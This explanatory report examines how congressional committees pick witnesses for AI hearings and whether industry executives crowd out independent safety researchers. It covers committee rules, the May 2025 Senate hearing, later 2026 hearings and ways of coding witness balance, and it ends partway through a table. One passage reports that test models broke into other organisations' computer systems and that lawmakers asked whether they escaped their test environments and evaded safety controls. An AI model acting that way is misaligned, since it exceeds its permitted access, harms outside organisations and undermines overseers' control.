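# Witness selection and the balance of views at congressional AI hearings

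## How a committee chooses its witnesses

A congressional hearing is a formal session, normally public, at which a United States House or Senate committee hears statements from invited witnesses and questions them. Committees do most of the detailed work on federal legislation, so their choice of witnesses shapes what members learn about a subject before acting on it. Committees now regularly hold hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), and critics say they favour company executives over independent safety researchers, meaning people who study the risks of AI systems and do not currently work for a company that builds them. For instance, all four witnesses at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 were executives.

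The majority party in each chamber chairs that chamber's committees, and the chair has the final say over most witness invitations. The ranking member, who is the senior member from the other party, also has a staff but has much less influence over who is invited.

### What a hearing is for

The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, divides hearings into four types in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Legislative hearings gather information on a bill or on a subject that may later need one, such as whether to license AI developers. The committee does not have to draft or take up a bill as a result. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch runs its programmes. Investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, so they tend to be more adversarial, and their witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena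 and on oath. Confirmation hearings, which only the Senate holds, examine the president's nominees for high office. The types overlap, and each chamber has a single set of rules for all of them.

The type of hearing affects what a fair panel looks like. A committee investigating one company will call that company's officers, and few people would see this as favouritism. The same witness list would be much harder to defend at a hearing on a bill to regulate the whole industry.

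Committees also use hearings to make a case in public. Before scheduling one, senators and staff work out what information they need and which points they want to make, according to the scheduling guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. A chair who picks witnesses to support a position is using the hearing in an ordinary way.

A briefing is an informal session for members or staff, often private, and the rules for hearings do not apply to it. Under Senate Rule XXVI, printed in full in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, most committees must announce a hearing's date, place and subject a week ahead and collect a written statement from each witness at least a day before. The hearing must be public unless the committee votes to close it for a listed reason, such as national defence. The committee must also post a recording or transcript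 online within 21 business days. A researcher who briefs half a dozen aides may influence a bill more than a witness does, but the public usually cannot find out that the briefing took place.

### From subject to witness list

Witness selection starts with the chair, who in both chambers controls the hearing schedule and sets the agenda, including the subject and title. A hearing on winning a technological race with China calls for different experts than one on the risks of advanced AI, even if both end up discussing the same bill.

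The preparation checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series begins with a memorandum to the chair, which covers the need for the hearing, its scope and expected outcome, possible witnesses, and "political considerations". The chair approves the hearing after this memorandum, so the majority may already have a panel in mind by the time the minority's staff start suggesting people.

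Staff next identify candidates and often interview them before any official invitation goes out. They consider people from government agencies, universities, businesses and interest groups, as well as private citizens, according to the witness guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Staff learn from an interview how well a person speaks and roughly what the person will say.

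The ranking member's staff propose their own witnesses, usually in talks with the majority's staff. The two staffs then settle the number of witnesses and who they will be. Neither chamber's rules fix a number of witnesses or a ratio between the parties, and a committee may invite as many as it likes over any number of days. Committees settle much of this by custom. The Congressional Research Service notes in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) that many House committees follow long-standing practices that they have never written down.

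A few committees have firmer written rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Rules in the 115th Congress* (2017) covers those in force in 2017 and 2018. Foreign Relations then let its ranking member call as many non-governmental witnesses as the majority, and Armed Services required the chair to consult the ranking member before naming any witnesses. Commerce, which held the May 2025 hearing, had no rule on the matter. Committees can change their rules with each new Congress, so these may have changed since.

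Once the witness list is firm, staff invite the witnesses informally, and the chair usually follows with a formal letter. The letter gives the purpose, date and place of the hearing, and often a time limit for the oral statement and a deadline for the written one. The chair normally sends the letter even to witnesses the minority chose.

Committees must give public notice of a hearing at least a week ahead, but the notice need only state the date, place and subject. Committees often list the expected witnesses too. Some House committees must also tell their own members who will testify. Energy and Commerce and Homeland Security must do so 48 hours ahead, and Oversight and Government Reform three calendar days ahead. An outside group that objects to a panel may have two days to say so.

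Committees can also give less than a week's notice for "good cause". In the Senate, the committee decides whether there is good cause. A House chair needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, which gives the House minority a little influence over whether a hearing can be held on short notice.

### No general duty of balance

Neither chamber requires a committee to hear both sides, and nobody has a right to appear. Senate committees generally try to include a range of views, the Congressional Research Service says, but they may invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. According to the witness guide in its *House Committee Hearings* (2015) series, House committees have the same freedom and may arrange testimony in whatever way best "communicates the intent of the committee".

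The Senate Finance Committee comes closest to an exception. Its rules allow every committee member to choose witnesses. They also direct staff to try to schedule witnesses so as to reach "a balance of views early in the hearings", but don't require staff to achieve it.

A Senate committee's own members enforce rules like these, and the full Senate generally cannot enforce them later on the floor. House committees likewise interpret their own rules. A breach of a House rule, rather than a committee rule, can be grounds for objecting to the resulting bill on the floor, but only if a committee member raised the point in time and the committee handled it improperly. Someone whose only objection is that a panel is lopsided can do little more than complain to members or the press.

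This arrangement is defensible because what counts as balance depends on the question. Witnesses on chip exports, for example, might divide along lines unrelated to AI safety. A committee with several days of hearings can also hear each side on a different day. The drawback is that the majority largely decides what the sides are.

### The minority's right to call witnesses

The strongest protection in the rules is based on party, not viewpoint. House Rule XI, clause 2(j)(1), and the nearly identical Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 4(d), entitle a committee's minority members to call "witnesses selected by the minority" to testify on the subject "during at least one day of hearing thereon". A majority of the minority members must submit the request to the chair before the hearing is complete, so a ranking member cannot invoke the right alone. The Senate rule exempts the Appropriations Committee.

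Hearing minority witnesses was already customary when the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 made it a right. A joint committee on reform had argued in 1966 that the minority needed a minimum safeguard for the infrequent occasions when its witnesses got no time. Members seldom invoke the rule. The guide to it in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) series calls it a "backstop", since in most hearings the majority invites minority witnesses after negotiation. The recent requests were all signed letters to the chair. The guide's examples of hearings with extra days include those held by the House Financial Services Committee on 26 and 28 April 2017 and by Ways and Means on 24 March and 1 April 2004. Senators have even less occasion to use their version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015), because each senator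 has more individual influence over the chamber's business and the chamber has a tradition of comity.

A separate day helps the minority less than a seat on the main panel, partly because the chair still runs it. The chair picks the date and place "under a reasonable schedule", and Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019) notes that there is no hard deadline. The chair also decides whether the minority's witnesses appear separately or together. The committee can refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject, so the title the chair first chose also limits what the minority's witnesses can discuss. In the House, the majority can then schedule another day to hear more of its own witnesses.

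The bigger loss from hearing witnesses on separate days is that they can't respond to each other. Committees often use a panel when they expect disagreement, and some observers think the format produces livelier debate and more pertinent information. A safety researcher sitting beside an executive can dispute the executive's claim within minutes, and a senator can put the same question to both. If the researcher testifies a week later, the executive will no longer be there to respond, and quite possibly the reporters won't be there either.

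The minority's right to a day of its own witnesses gives it some bargaining power. A chair who refuses the minority any seat risks a second day of hearings, and conceding one seat is easier. Under the rules of two House committees, Education and Workforce and House Administration, the minority may waive the right, or treat it as fulfilled, if the chair allows it at least one witness. By contrast, the chair of House Financial Services needs the ranking member's agreement on the date, time and place of a minority day.

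### When an invited person declines

Most people accept an invitation to testify because it lets them publicise their views. If someone declines, the committee can invite somebody else or issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to produce documents. Committees use subpoenas mostly in investigations. For an ordinary policy hearing on AI, they are more likely to find a substitute or leave the place empty.

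Ranking members usually have less say over subpoenaing witnesses in the House than in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service, in *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), found that most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena, although many require the chair to consult or notify the ranking member. Senate committees usually require the ranking member's agreement. On the Senate Commerce Committee, the chair needs the ranking member's approval but may go ahead if the ranking member doesn't object within 72 hours, excluding weekends. If the ranking member does object, the committee can still authorise the subpoena by a vote.

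Under House rules, a subpoena may be enforced only as the House authorises or directs. Several House committees have rules that provide for citing an offender to the full House for contempt.

All this does little to help a minority question a reluctant executive. The survey lists no committee whose ranking member can authorise a subpoena alone. If the minority calls a witness under its special right and the witness declines, the committee may issue a subpoena but does not have to.

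### Four seats, split three to one

Suppose a Senate committee with 15 majority and 13 minority members plans a hearing on American leadership in AI, and the two parties' staffs agree on four witnesses, three chosen by the chair and one by the ranking member.

The chair invites three industry witnesses: the chief executive of an AI developer, a vice-president of a chip maker and the head of a trade association. The chair needs nobody's consent to choose them. The ranking member's staff would like a safety researcher, a labour economist and a state attorney general, but they have only one seat and give it to the researcher.

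The researcher in that seat makes an opening statement, files written testimony and can answer the three executives directly. If all 13 minority members attend, they can put all their questions to her. But the minority cannot force a second seat onto the panel or change the hearing's subject. If the chair dislikes the researcher, the ranking member may also have to bargain over the choice of witness.

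The economist and the attorney general can testify in person only if seven of the 13 request it before the hearing ends. The chair must then grant a day for their testimony, but may schedule it for the following week and does not have to bring the executives back. An easier option is to ask the committee to print what the two would have said. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (Heitshusen, 2026), a hearing record may contain letters and testimony from people who did not appear.

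The chair's power is also limited. Seven minority members can secure a day for their own witnesses by signing a request, even if the chair objects. If the chip maker's vice-president declines to come, a chair under a rule like Senate Commerce's needs a committee vote to override the ranking member's objection to a subpoena. With 15 majority members and 13 minority members, the chair would win that vote only if the majority attended and voted together.

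On this panel the party split matches the split between industry and independent witnesses, but it didn't have to. A chair who worried about AI risk could have given one of the three majority seats to a second safety researcher. A ranking member could have given the minority's only seat to an executive, perhaps from a company with many employees in the member's state or district. If a panel has only executives, the chair may have shut the minority out, or the minority may have wanted an executive too, and a reader can't tell which from the names alone.

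## The May 2025 Senate hearing and the dispute over executive witnesses

The Senate Commerce Committee titled its 8 May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in its announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that he wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain" and avoid "European-style regulations". The announcement divided the supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software, and presented the four witnesses as representing these parts.

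Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lisa Su runs the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which operates data centres for AI companies. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that Microsoft works with the other three companies and that each company's success depends on the others'. The witnesses therefore had little commercial reason to contradict one another in public.

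### Who chose the witnesses

The public record does not show whether the Democrats chose any of the four witnesses. Neither the announcement nor the full text of the hearing, which Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*, includes this information.

There are only weak hints about who picked each witness. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, represents Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters, and she called the hearing an "especially prideful moment for the Pacific Northwest" because Smith and Altman were there, which might suggest she picked them. But Cruz pointed out that Su was a Texan and praised a CoreWeave data centre in Plano, Texas, which by the same reasoning would suggest he picked Su and CoreWeave's witness.

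Cantwell did not seem to want a different panel. Her opening statement criticised President Trump's use of export controls in trade talks and the failure of seven AI bills that the committee had passed the year before. She said of the witnesses, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best", and her office put that line at the top of its press release, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* (Senate Commerce Committee). No Democrat at the hearing objected to the panel or asked for a separate day of minority witnesses, most likely because both parties were content with four executives.

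### Agreement on building, a small split on standards

All four witnesses wanted more electricity and faster permits. Smith said Microsoft can usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers takes 18 to 24 months. Intrator called the permitting process "excruciating".

They also wanted one light set of federal rules. Altman said that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad", and no witness spoke up when Senator Cynthia Lummis asked if any disagreed. Cruz ended by asking whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other way for federal law to override the states. The witnesses agreed more about who should regulate than about what the rules should contain. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant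 but liked the idea of a single federal approach. Su asked for "really thoughtful regulation", and Smith thought the federal government should lead on product safety and reviews before release.

The witnesses split most clearly when Cantwell asked for a yes or no on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, needed to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

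The disagreement over standards was smaller than it sounds. Cantwell compared the standards she had in mind to HTTP and HTML, which let computers exchange and display web pages, so she was asking about compatibility at least as much as safety. Smith added that industry usually creates standards before NIST adopts them. Altman later said he was fine with that order and mainly worried about governments setting standards too early. The senators were arguably further apart than the witnesses. Cruz said "standards" was often a code word for regulation, whereas Todd Young, a fellow Republican, argued that other countries would write the standards if the United States did not.

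### Altman's change of position

Altman had last testified to Congress in May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, where he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could "take that license away" from a developer that failed to meet safety standards. When Cruz asked in 2025 how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the European Union's, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

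In a summary of the hearing, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman called any rule requiring developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". Altman's answer was narrower, because Cruz had asked about government approval. It still reversed his earlier support for licensing, since a licence is a form of government approval.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said he knew of nobody on his side proposing European-style approval, and asked if self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that "some policy is good". He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining his change of mind. No senator brought up the licensing agency or asked why he had dropped it.

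### What a safety researcher could have disputed

Axios (2025) concluded that in Washington "Safety, civil rights and moving slowly are out". That overstates it a little. Ed Markey spent much of his time on discrimination by algorithms, and several other senators asked about safety. But only companies were there to answer them. An independent safety researcher could have contested the answers to at least these questions:

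- Who outside Microsoft checks its Copilot assistant before release? John Hickenlooper asked about independent reviewers. Smith described OpenAI's internal process, a safety board that the two companies share, a second board inside Microsoft, and "red teams" that attack the product to find its flaws. He named no outside reviewer.
- Would voluntary independent evaluations help? Altman said external testers were already "a critical part of that process". A researcher could have asked who picks the testers, how much access they get, and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.
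- Are models becoming more accurate? Amy Klobuchar cited a *New York Times* report that false answers were getting worse, and asked what metrics OpenAI used. Altman said that they were "getting much better" and gave no figures.
- What happened to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill? Cruz told the panel that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact the state legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. No witness corrected him.
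- Should federal law override state AI laws? A researcher could have asked which safety rules would remain if Congress blocked the states and then passed nothing itself.
- Could AI escape human control? John Fetterman came closest to asking this when he raised "the singularity", the idea that AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate. Altman called for "humility and some caution". A researcher could have said what warning signs to look for and what a company should do on seeing them.

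### The critics' case

The complaint about executive witnesses predates the May 2025 panel. At the 2023 hearing, Altman testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, so two of the three witnesses came from companies. Senators were friendly enough that John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman if he would be qualified to run the new regulator. Critics saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Marcus raised this risk at the hearing, warning that burdensome rules could keep out small companies while changing little at large ones.

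The criticism grew that September, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI for senators. Of the 22 reported attendees, 13 were technology chief executives. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both objected to letting industry leaders advise the Senate in private. The forum was closer to a briefing than a hearing, so Schumer's guest list is weak evidence of how committee chairs pick witnesses. Still, critics could cite the share of executives, and the forum showed that Democrats could also convene a group made up mostly of executives.

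The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* is the sharpest published attack on the May 2025 hearing. It argues that the executives said precisely what they wanted from the government but were vague about what AI would do for the country. OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in the previous year, up from $260,000 the year before that, and had already asked the government to override state attempts to regulate it. The magazine wrote that senators of both parties appeared "credulous" and failed to ask basic questions, such as what "artificial general intelligence" means or why the companies were losing so much money on AI.

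That complaint is more about the senators' questions than the witness list. It's hard to find a named critic who objected at the time that this panel had no safety researcher. Some observers liked the hearing. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, disliked Cruz's rhetoric but found the discussion "enlightening", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, praised its "frank discussions across a wide range of AI governance issues".

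In 2023 critics suspected Altman of self-interest because he asked for licences, and in 2025 because he opposed them. Either suspicion may be right, but a capture argument that fits both positions can't show which policy is better. A sounder complaint is that every witness in May 2025 had a financial stake in the outcome. Altman partly conceded this when he said "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit" while urging senators to help American companies win on products.

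### What can be said for the panel

The simplest defence of the witness list is that the hearing was about industrial capacity, and this is a good answer for perhaps half of what the senators discussed. A committee that wants to know why data centres take so long to build should ask the people who build them, and an expert on AI risk would have had little to add about wetlands permits. But it is a poor answer for state laws, prior approval and independent testing, which are questions about how to govern AI. The committee had also settled part of the argument in advance. Its announcement said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation, and didn't mention whether some of those barriers were worth keeping.

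Executives also know things that outsiders would struggle to establish on their own. Altman told the committee that the national laboratories were the only partners to which OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Smith described how Microsoft and OpenAI jointly decide whether to release a product. Such knowledge is a reason to invite executives, but it doesn't justify inviting only them. A committee can add a fifth witness, and someone who has studied release decisions would know which follow-up question to ask.

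The most interesting defence is that public questioning holds powerful people to account. Some of this happened in May 2025. Smith promised Fetterman that Microsoft's data centres would not raise their neighbours' electricity prices, a promise anyone can now quote to him. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Altman to explain OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Senators also had a week to submit questions for the record, and the witnesses had two more weeks to answer. But *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the audience as "largely friendly and deferential", and the senators' failure to ask about licensing supports this description. Two later episodes are a better test of the defence.

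### The August 2026 letters

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for immediate public hearings. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to "answer questions under oath" and the public to hear from independent experts as well (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). So some of the industry's strongest critics in Congress wanted executives to testify more, provided that they faced hard questions and were not the only witnesses.

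Johnson and Republican committee chairs control the scheduling of hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. The article ran under a headline wrongly claiming that only Johnson could make the requested hearings happen. The letter asks Johnson to work with "the committees of jurisdiction", and any chair whose committee covered the subject could have invited the executives without waiting for him. The Democrats had good reason to write to Johnson, since a Speaker can pressure chairs, but their main difficulty was that they chaired no committees.

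House Democrats could still write to the companies directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that a letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and one to Anthropic had 22. In the letters, the members asked how the models had escaped their test environments, whether they had evaded safety controls, and what had changed since. Both companies replied, but according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he asked for. At a hearing, he could have pressed the point on camera instead of having to write another letter.

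Congress held a hearing on "Rogue AI" that September, which belongs in the wider count of witnesses. Johnson appeared at the White House with executives Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Jensen Huang before Congress

Huang, the chief executive of chip maker Nvidia, fared much worse in December 2026. Members of both parties suspected that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and they wanted to know about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

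Huang first faced House members on 1 December, in a closed-door interview (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). The public hearing came two days later, before the Senate Banking Committee. As it opened, Tim Scott, the Republican chair, told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents, and Warren, the ranking member, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

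According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Huang said under questioning that he had not told the government about the relationship, an apparent breach of the terms of his security clearance. He denied knowing that chips were being diverted. Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, and said afterwards that Huang had lied to Congress. The committee also planned to question the commerce secretary on 17 December, and subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely.

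So public questioning can hold an executive to account, at least when both parties are hostile and have a specific allegation to pursue. Neither condition held in May 2025, when the chair and the ranking member both wanted the witnesses' companies to grow faster. Warren made Huang defend an earlier public statement, which no senator had done with Altman. The Huang hearing was also about smuggling and national security, where senators can compare a company's claims with shipping records. Without an expert independent of the company, it is harder for them to check whether a model is safe to release.

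In August, some Democratic members had to ask a Republican Speaker for hearings. Their party will schedule hearings once it takes control of Congress in January 2027.

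## How to measure the balance of witnesses

Finding out whether committees generally favour companies requires counting witnesses over many hearings, since one panel of four executives can't show a general pattern. The rules for classifying witnesses should be fixed before anyone sees the totals. They need as much scrutiny as the totals, because a small change in who counts as "industry" can turn a minority of witnesses into a majority.

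### Choosing the hearings

A count needs a rule for which hearings to include, such as every public hearing in one Congress with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in its title. Other people can check a rule like this, though it will miss some hearings on chips or data centres. Choosing hearings from memory is worse, since critics tend to remember the panels that annoyed them. Investigations of particular companies need a separate tally.

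A count of hearings leaves out closed sessions such as Schumer's in 2023, which Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Companies get into such sessions, but so do people who have warned about AI risk. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders, a Vermont senator, would hold one on 16 September 2026 with three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Measuring access as a whole requires a second list for events like these, and that list will always be incomplete.

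The committee's web page or the printed hearing record is the best source for witness names. POPVOX's *Senate Witness Explorer* extracts them automatically from official Senate records, which saves time but can fail. Its entry for a September 2025 hearing on chatbots shows no witnesses, while Penn Libraries' catalogue entry for the hearing record, *Examining the harm of AI chatbots* (2026), lists five. Press releases are riskier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, about a 2026 hearing on AI and telecommunications, names only Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who agreed with Cantwell that voluntary self-certification was not enough. Anyone coding from that release alone would record only one witness.

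### Coding the witnesses

Each witness needs separate entries for current employer, past employers and funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, and used to work at OpenAI. A coder with a single column would have to label him either independent, which leaves out his time at OpenAI, or industry, which leaves out his current job. Separate entries would record both, and he should be counted with the former insiders.

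Some employers are hard to classify. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum as a witness. Leading AI developers founded the Forum, so its director counts as an industry witness, even though the name suggests a research body. *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (House Science Committee, 2026) lists a co-founder of Generate:Biomedicines, a drug company that builds its own AI models. He also fits the definition of an industry witness, although his interests may have little in common with OpenAI's.

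Funding is harder to establish than employment. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as witnesses a former member of the Federal Trade Commission and three staff of policy institutes. By employer, none of the four was an industry witness. But policy institutes often take corporate donations, and the "Truth in Testimony" forms that House witnesses file cover federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government money, not gifts from companies. A coder has to look for donor lists elsewhere and write "unknown" where an institute doesn't publish one. Ties to industry don't always involve money, since groups that test AI models often depend on the developers for access.

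Witnesses' positions need their own columns because people with similar affiliations can disagree. The four executives who testified in May 2025 split three to one on whether NIST needed to set AI standards. A single column for or against regulation doesn't work either. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called for "deregulation and acceleration" but also urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI systems. It's better to code each witness's answers to specific questions, such as whether developers should have to test models before release or whether federal law should override state law, and to allow "did not say" as an answer.

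The coder has to take these answers from testimony. In its account of the June 2026 hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee attributes its points to "witnesses" as a group, so a reader can't tell whether all four agreed. Ideally two people code every witness separately, compare results, and publish the full list so others can apply a different rule.

### Recounting six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. She writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

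She gives two different totals for the witnesses. In the main text, she writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, or 63%. In her methods section, she writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, three at each of the first three hearings and four at each of the other three. No combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen, so leaving out a hearing can't explain the difference. The appendix is the better basis for a count because anyone can check it name by name.

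| Rule for counting a witness as industry | Witnesses out of 21 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leach's only code is technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also count those with a mixed code, such as academia and technology industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also count those coded as formerly in the industry | 13 | 62% |

Technology companies are the largest group under the first rule, but still a minority. They are a bare majority under the second, and only the third produces a share close to the one in Leach's text.

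The second rule adds Margaret Mitchell, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the critic who testified beside Altman in 2023. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The third rule adds Helen Toner and William Saunders, who appeared at a hearing on what insiders had seen. Counting these five as industry may be reasonable in a study of professional background, but it is a poor measure of how many witnesses spoke for the companies.

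Under the strict definition, an industry witness is a current employee of a company that builds, sells or supplies AI. Nine of the 21 witnesses (43%) meet it. They are the first eight plus Mitchell, whom the appendix lists as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even this group was mixed, since three of the nine ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media, and they testified about election deepfakes.

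Leach's main finding is that senators repeated three claims that industry witnesses repeatedly made, often without the witnesses' qualifications. The claims were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success advances American values. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

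That sequence is consistent with influence, but the order is reversed in another of her examples. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia scientist at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him there. Both men were using a common expression. People outside companies also used the language. The largest claim about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Leach codes only as an academic.

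Senators might also have picked up these ideas from the press or private meetings, and a chair may invite witnesses who already share the chair's views. Leach quotes representative statements but does not count them, and has no comparison group of hearings with fewer executives. A stronger test would compare what the same senators said before and after hearing from industry, or what senators who attended the hearings said with what those who did not attend said.

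### What is normal for Congress

Even an accurate share means little without a baseline. The best one comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, in which the political scientists Ban, Park and You assembled data on 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They matched each witness's affiliation against a list of more than a million organisations, drawn from sources such as lobbying disclosures and political donor records, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types.

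Federal officials were the largest group among witnesses whose affiliation was known, at 25%. Business (corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups) supplied about 17%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, and nonprofits 7.5%.

A panel with 50% business witnesses therefore looks three times as industry-heavy as normal, but the comparison is a little unfair because the baseline includes officials and many AI panels don't. Without officials of any kind, including those from Congress, the courts, and state and local government, the baseline rises to about 32% for business and 16% for think tanks and universities. In Leach's six hearings, 11 of the 20 witnesses who weren't officials (55%) came purely from business, counting the three media executives and lobbyists. That is well above the adjusted baseline, but 20 people are a small sample, and technical subjects may draw more companies.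 The data have no category for AI safety researchers, so they can't show how many to expect.

To learn when House committees look for expert information, Ban and colleagues compared hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached, using regressions that adjusted for differences between committees, subjects and Congresses. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses and a wider mix of them, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Hearings without a bill had larger shares from federal agencies, think tanks, universities and corporations. They suggest that a chair without a bill is still learning about the subject, while a chair with one wants to know who will support it. The May 2025 Senate panel, which was not considering a particular bill, matched the pattern for corporations but not for researchers.

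Divided government, when the president's party does not control the House, also changed the mix of witnesses. The share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. Government will be divided from January 2027, but the effect will probably be small, since a rise of two percentage points is one extra witness in 50.

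The third finding concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. House Republican leaders eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most (Energy and Commerce, and Science) with the other committees before and after the closure. The two committees' share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% relative to the earlier average, though one might expect them to invite more outside experts to fill the gap. The share stayed lower in the following Congresses.

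The likely reason is that the office's staff had helped committees find and judge experts. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers two committees and Congress cut committee staff at the same time. Still, it raises the possibility that a panel lacks researchers because committee staff did not know whom to call, rather than because they wanted to exclude researchers.

A separate question is whether committees learn more from some kinds of witnesses than from others. One study searched House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for words associated with analysis, such as "data", "estimate" and "percent". Federal officials and researchers used them most, and private citizens and religious groups least. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, federal officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did.

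The measure is rough. The study's appendix, *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, reports that it used 134 word stems and had a correlation of 0.6 with the judgements of human coders. One of the highest-scoring statements was only a witness asking whether a member meant "higher costs overall". Testimony with a high score can also be wrong, and a bereaved parent can give a committee information that isn't in any dataset.

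A seat also does not guarantee a serious exchange. Ban, Park and You, in *Scientists in Congress*, found that members of both parties grandstand more when they question research witnesses, especially when the witness is from a think tank or the subject is polarised. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis. A fuller measure of balance would therefore include the questions each witness received as well as the number of seats.

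### Seven AI hearings from 2025 and 2026

The seven hearings in the table are a hand-picked mix of industry-heavy and independent panels, so their totals can't be used to estimate the balance of all AI hearings. Witness names come from official lists or records, except those for June 2026, which come from Hendrix, and those for September 2026, which come from Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). "Safety researchers" means independent researchers whose main work is studying risks from AI systems.

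| Hearing | Witnesses | AI industry | Safety researchers | Former insiders | Others |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House Judiciary, 2 April 2025 | Alvaro Bedoya (former Federal Trade Commission member), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Joseph Coniglio (Information Technology & Innovation Foundation), Jessica Melugin (Competitive Enterprise Institute) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
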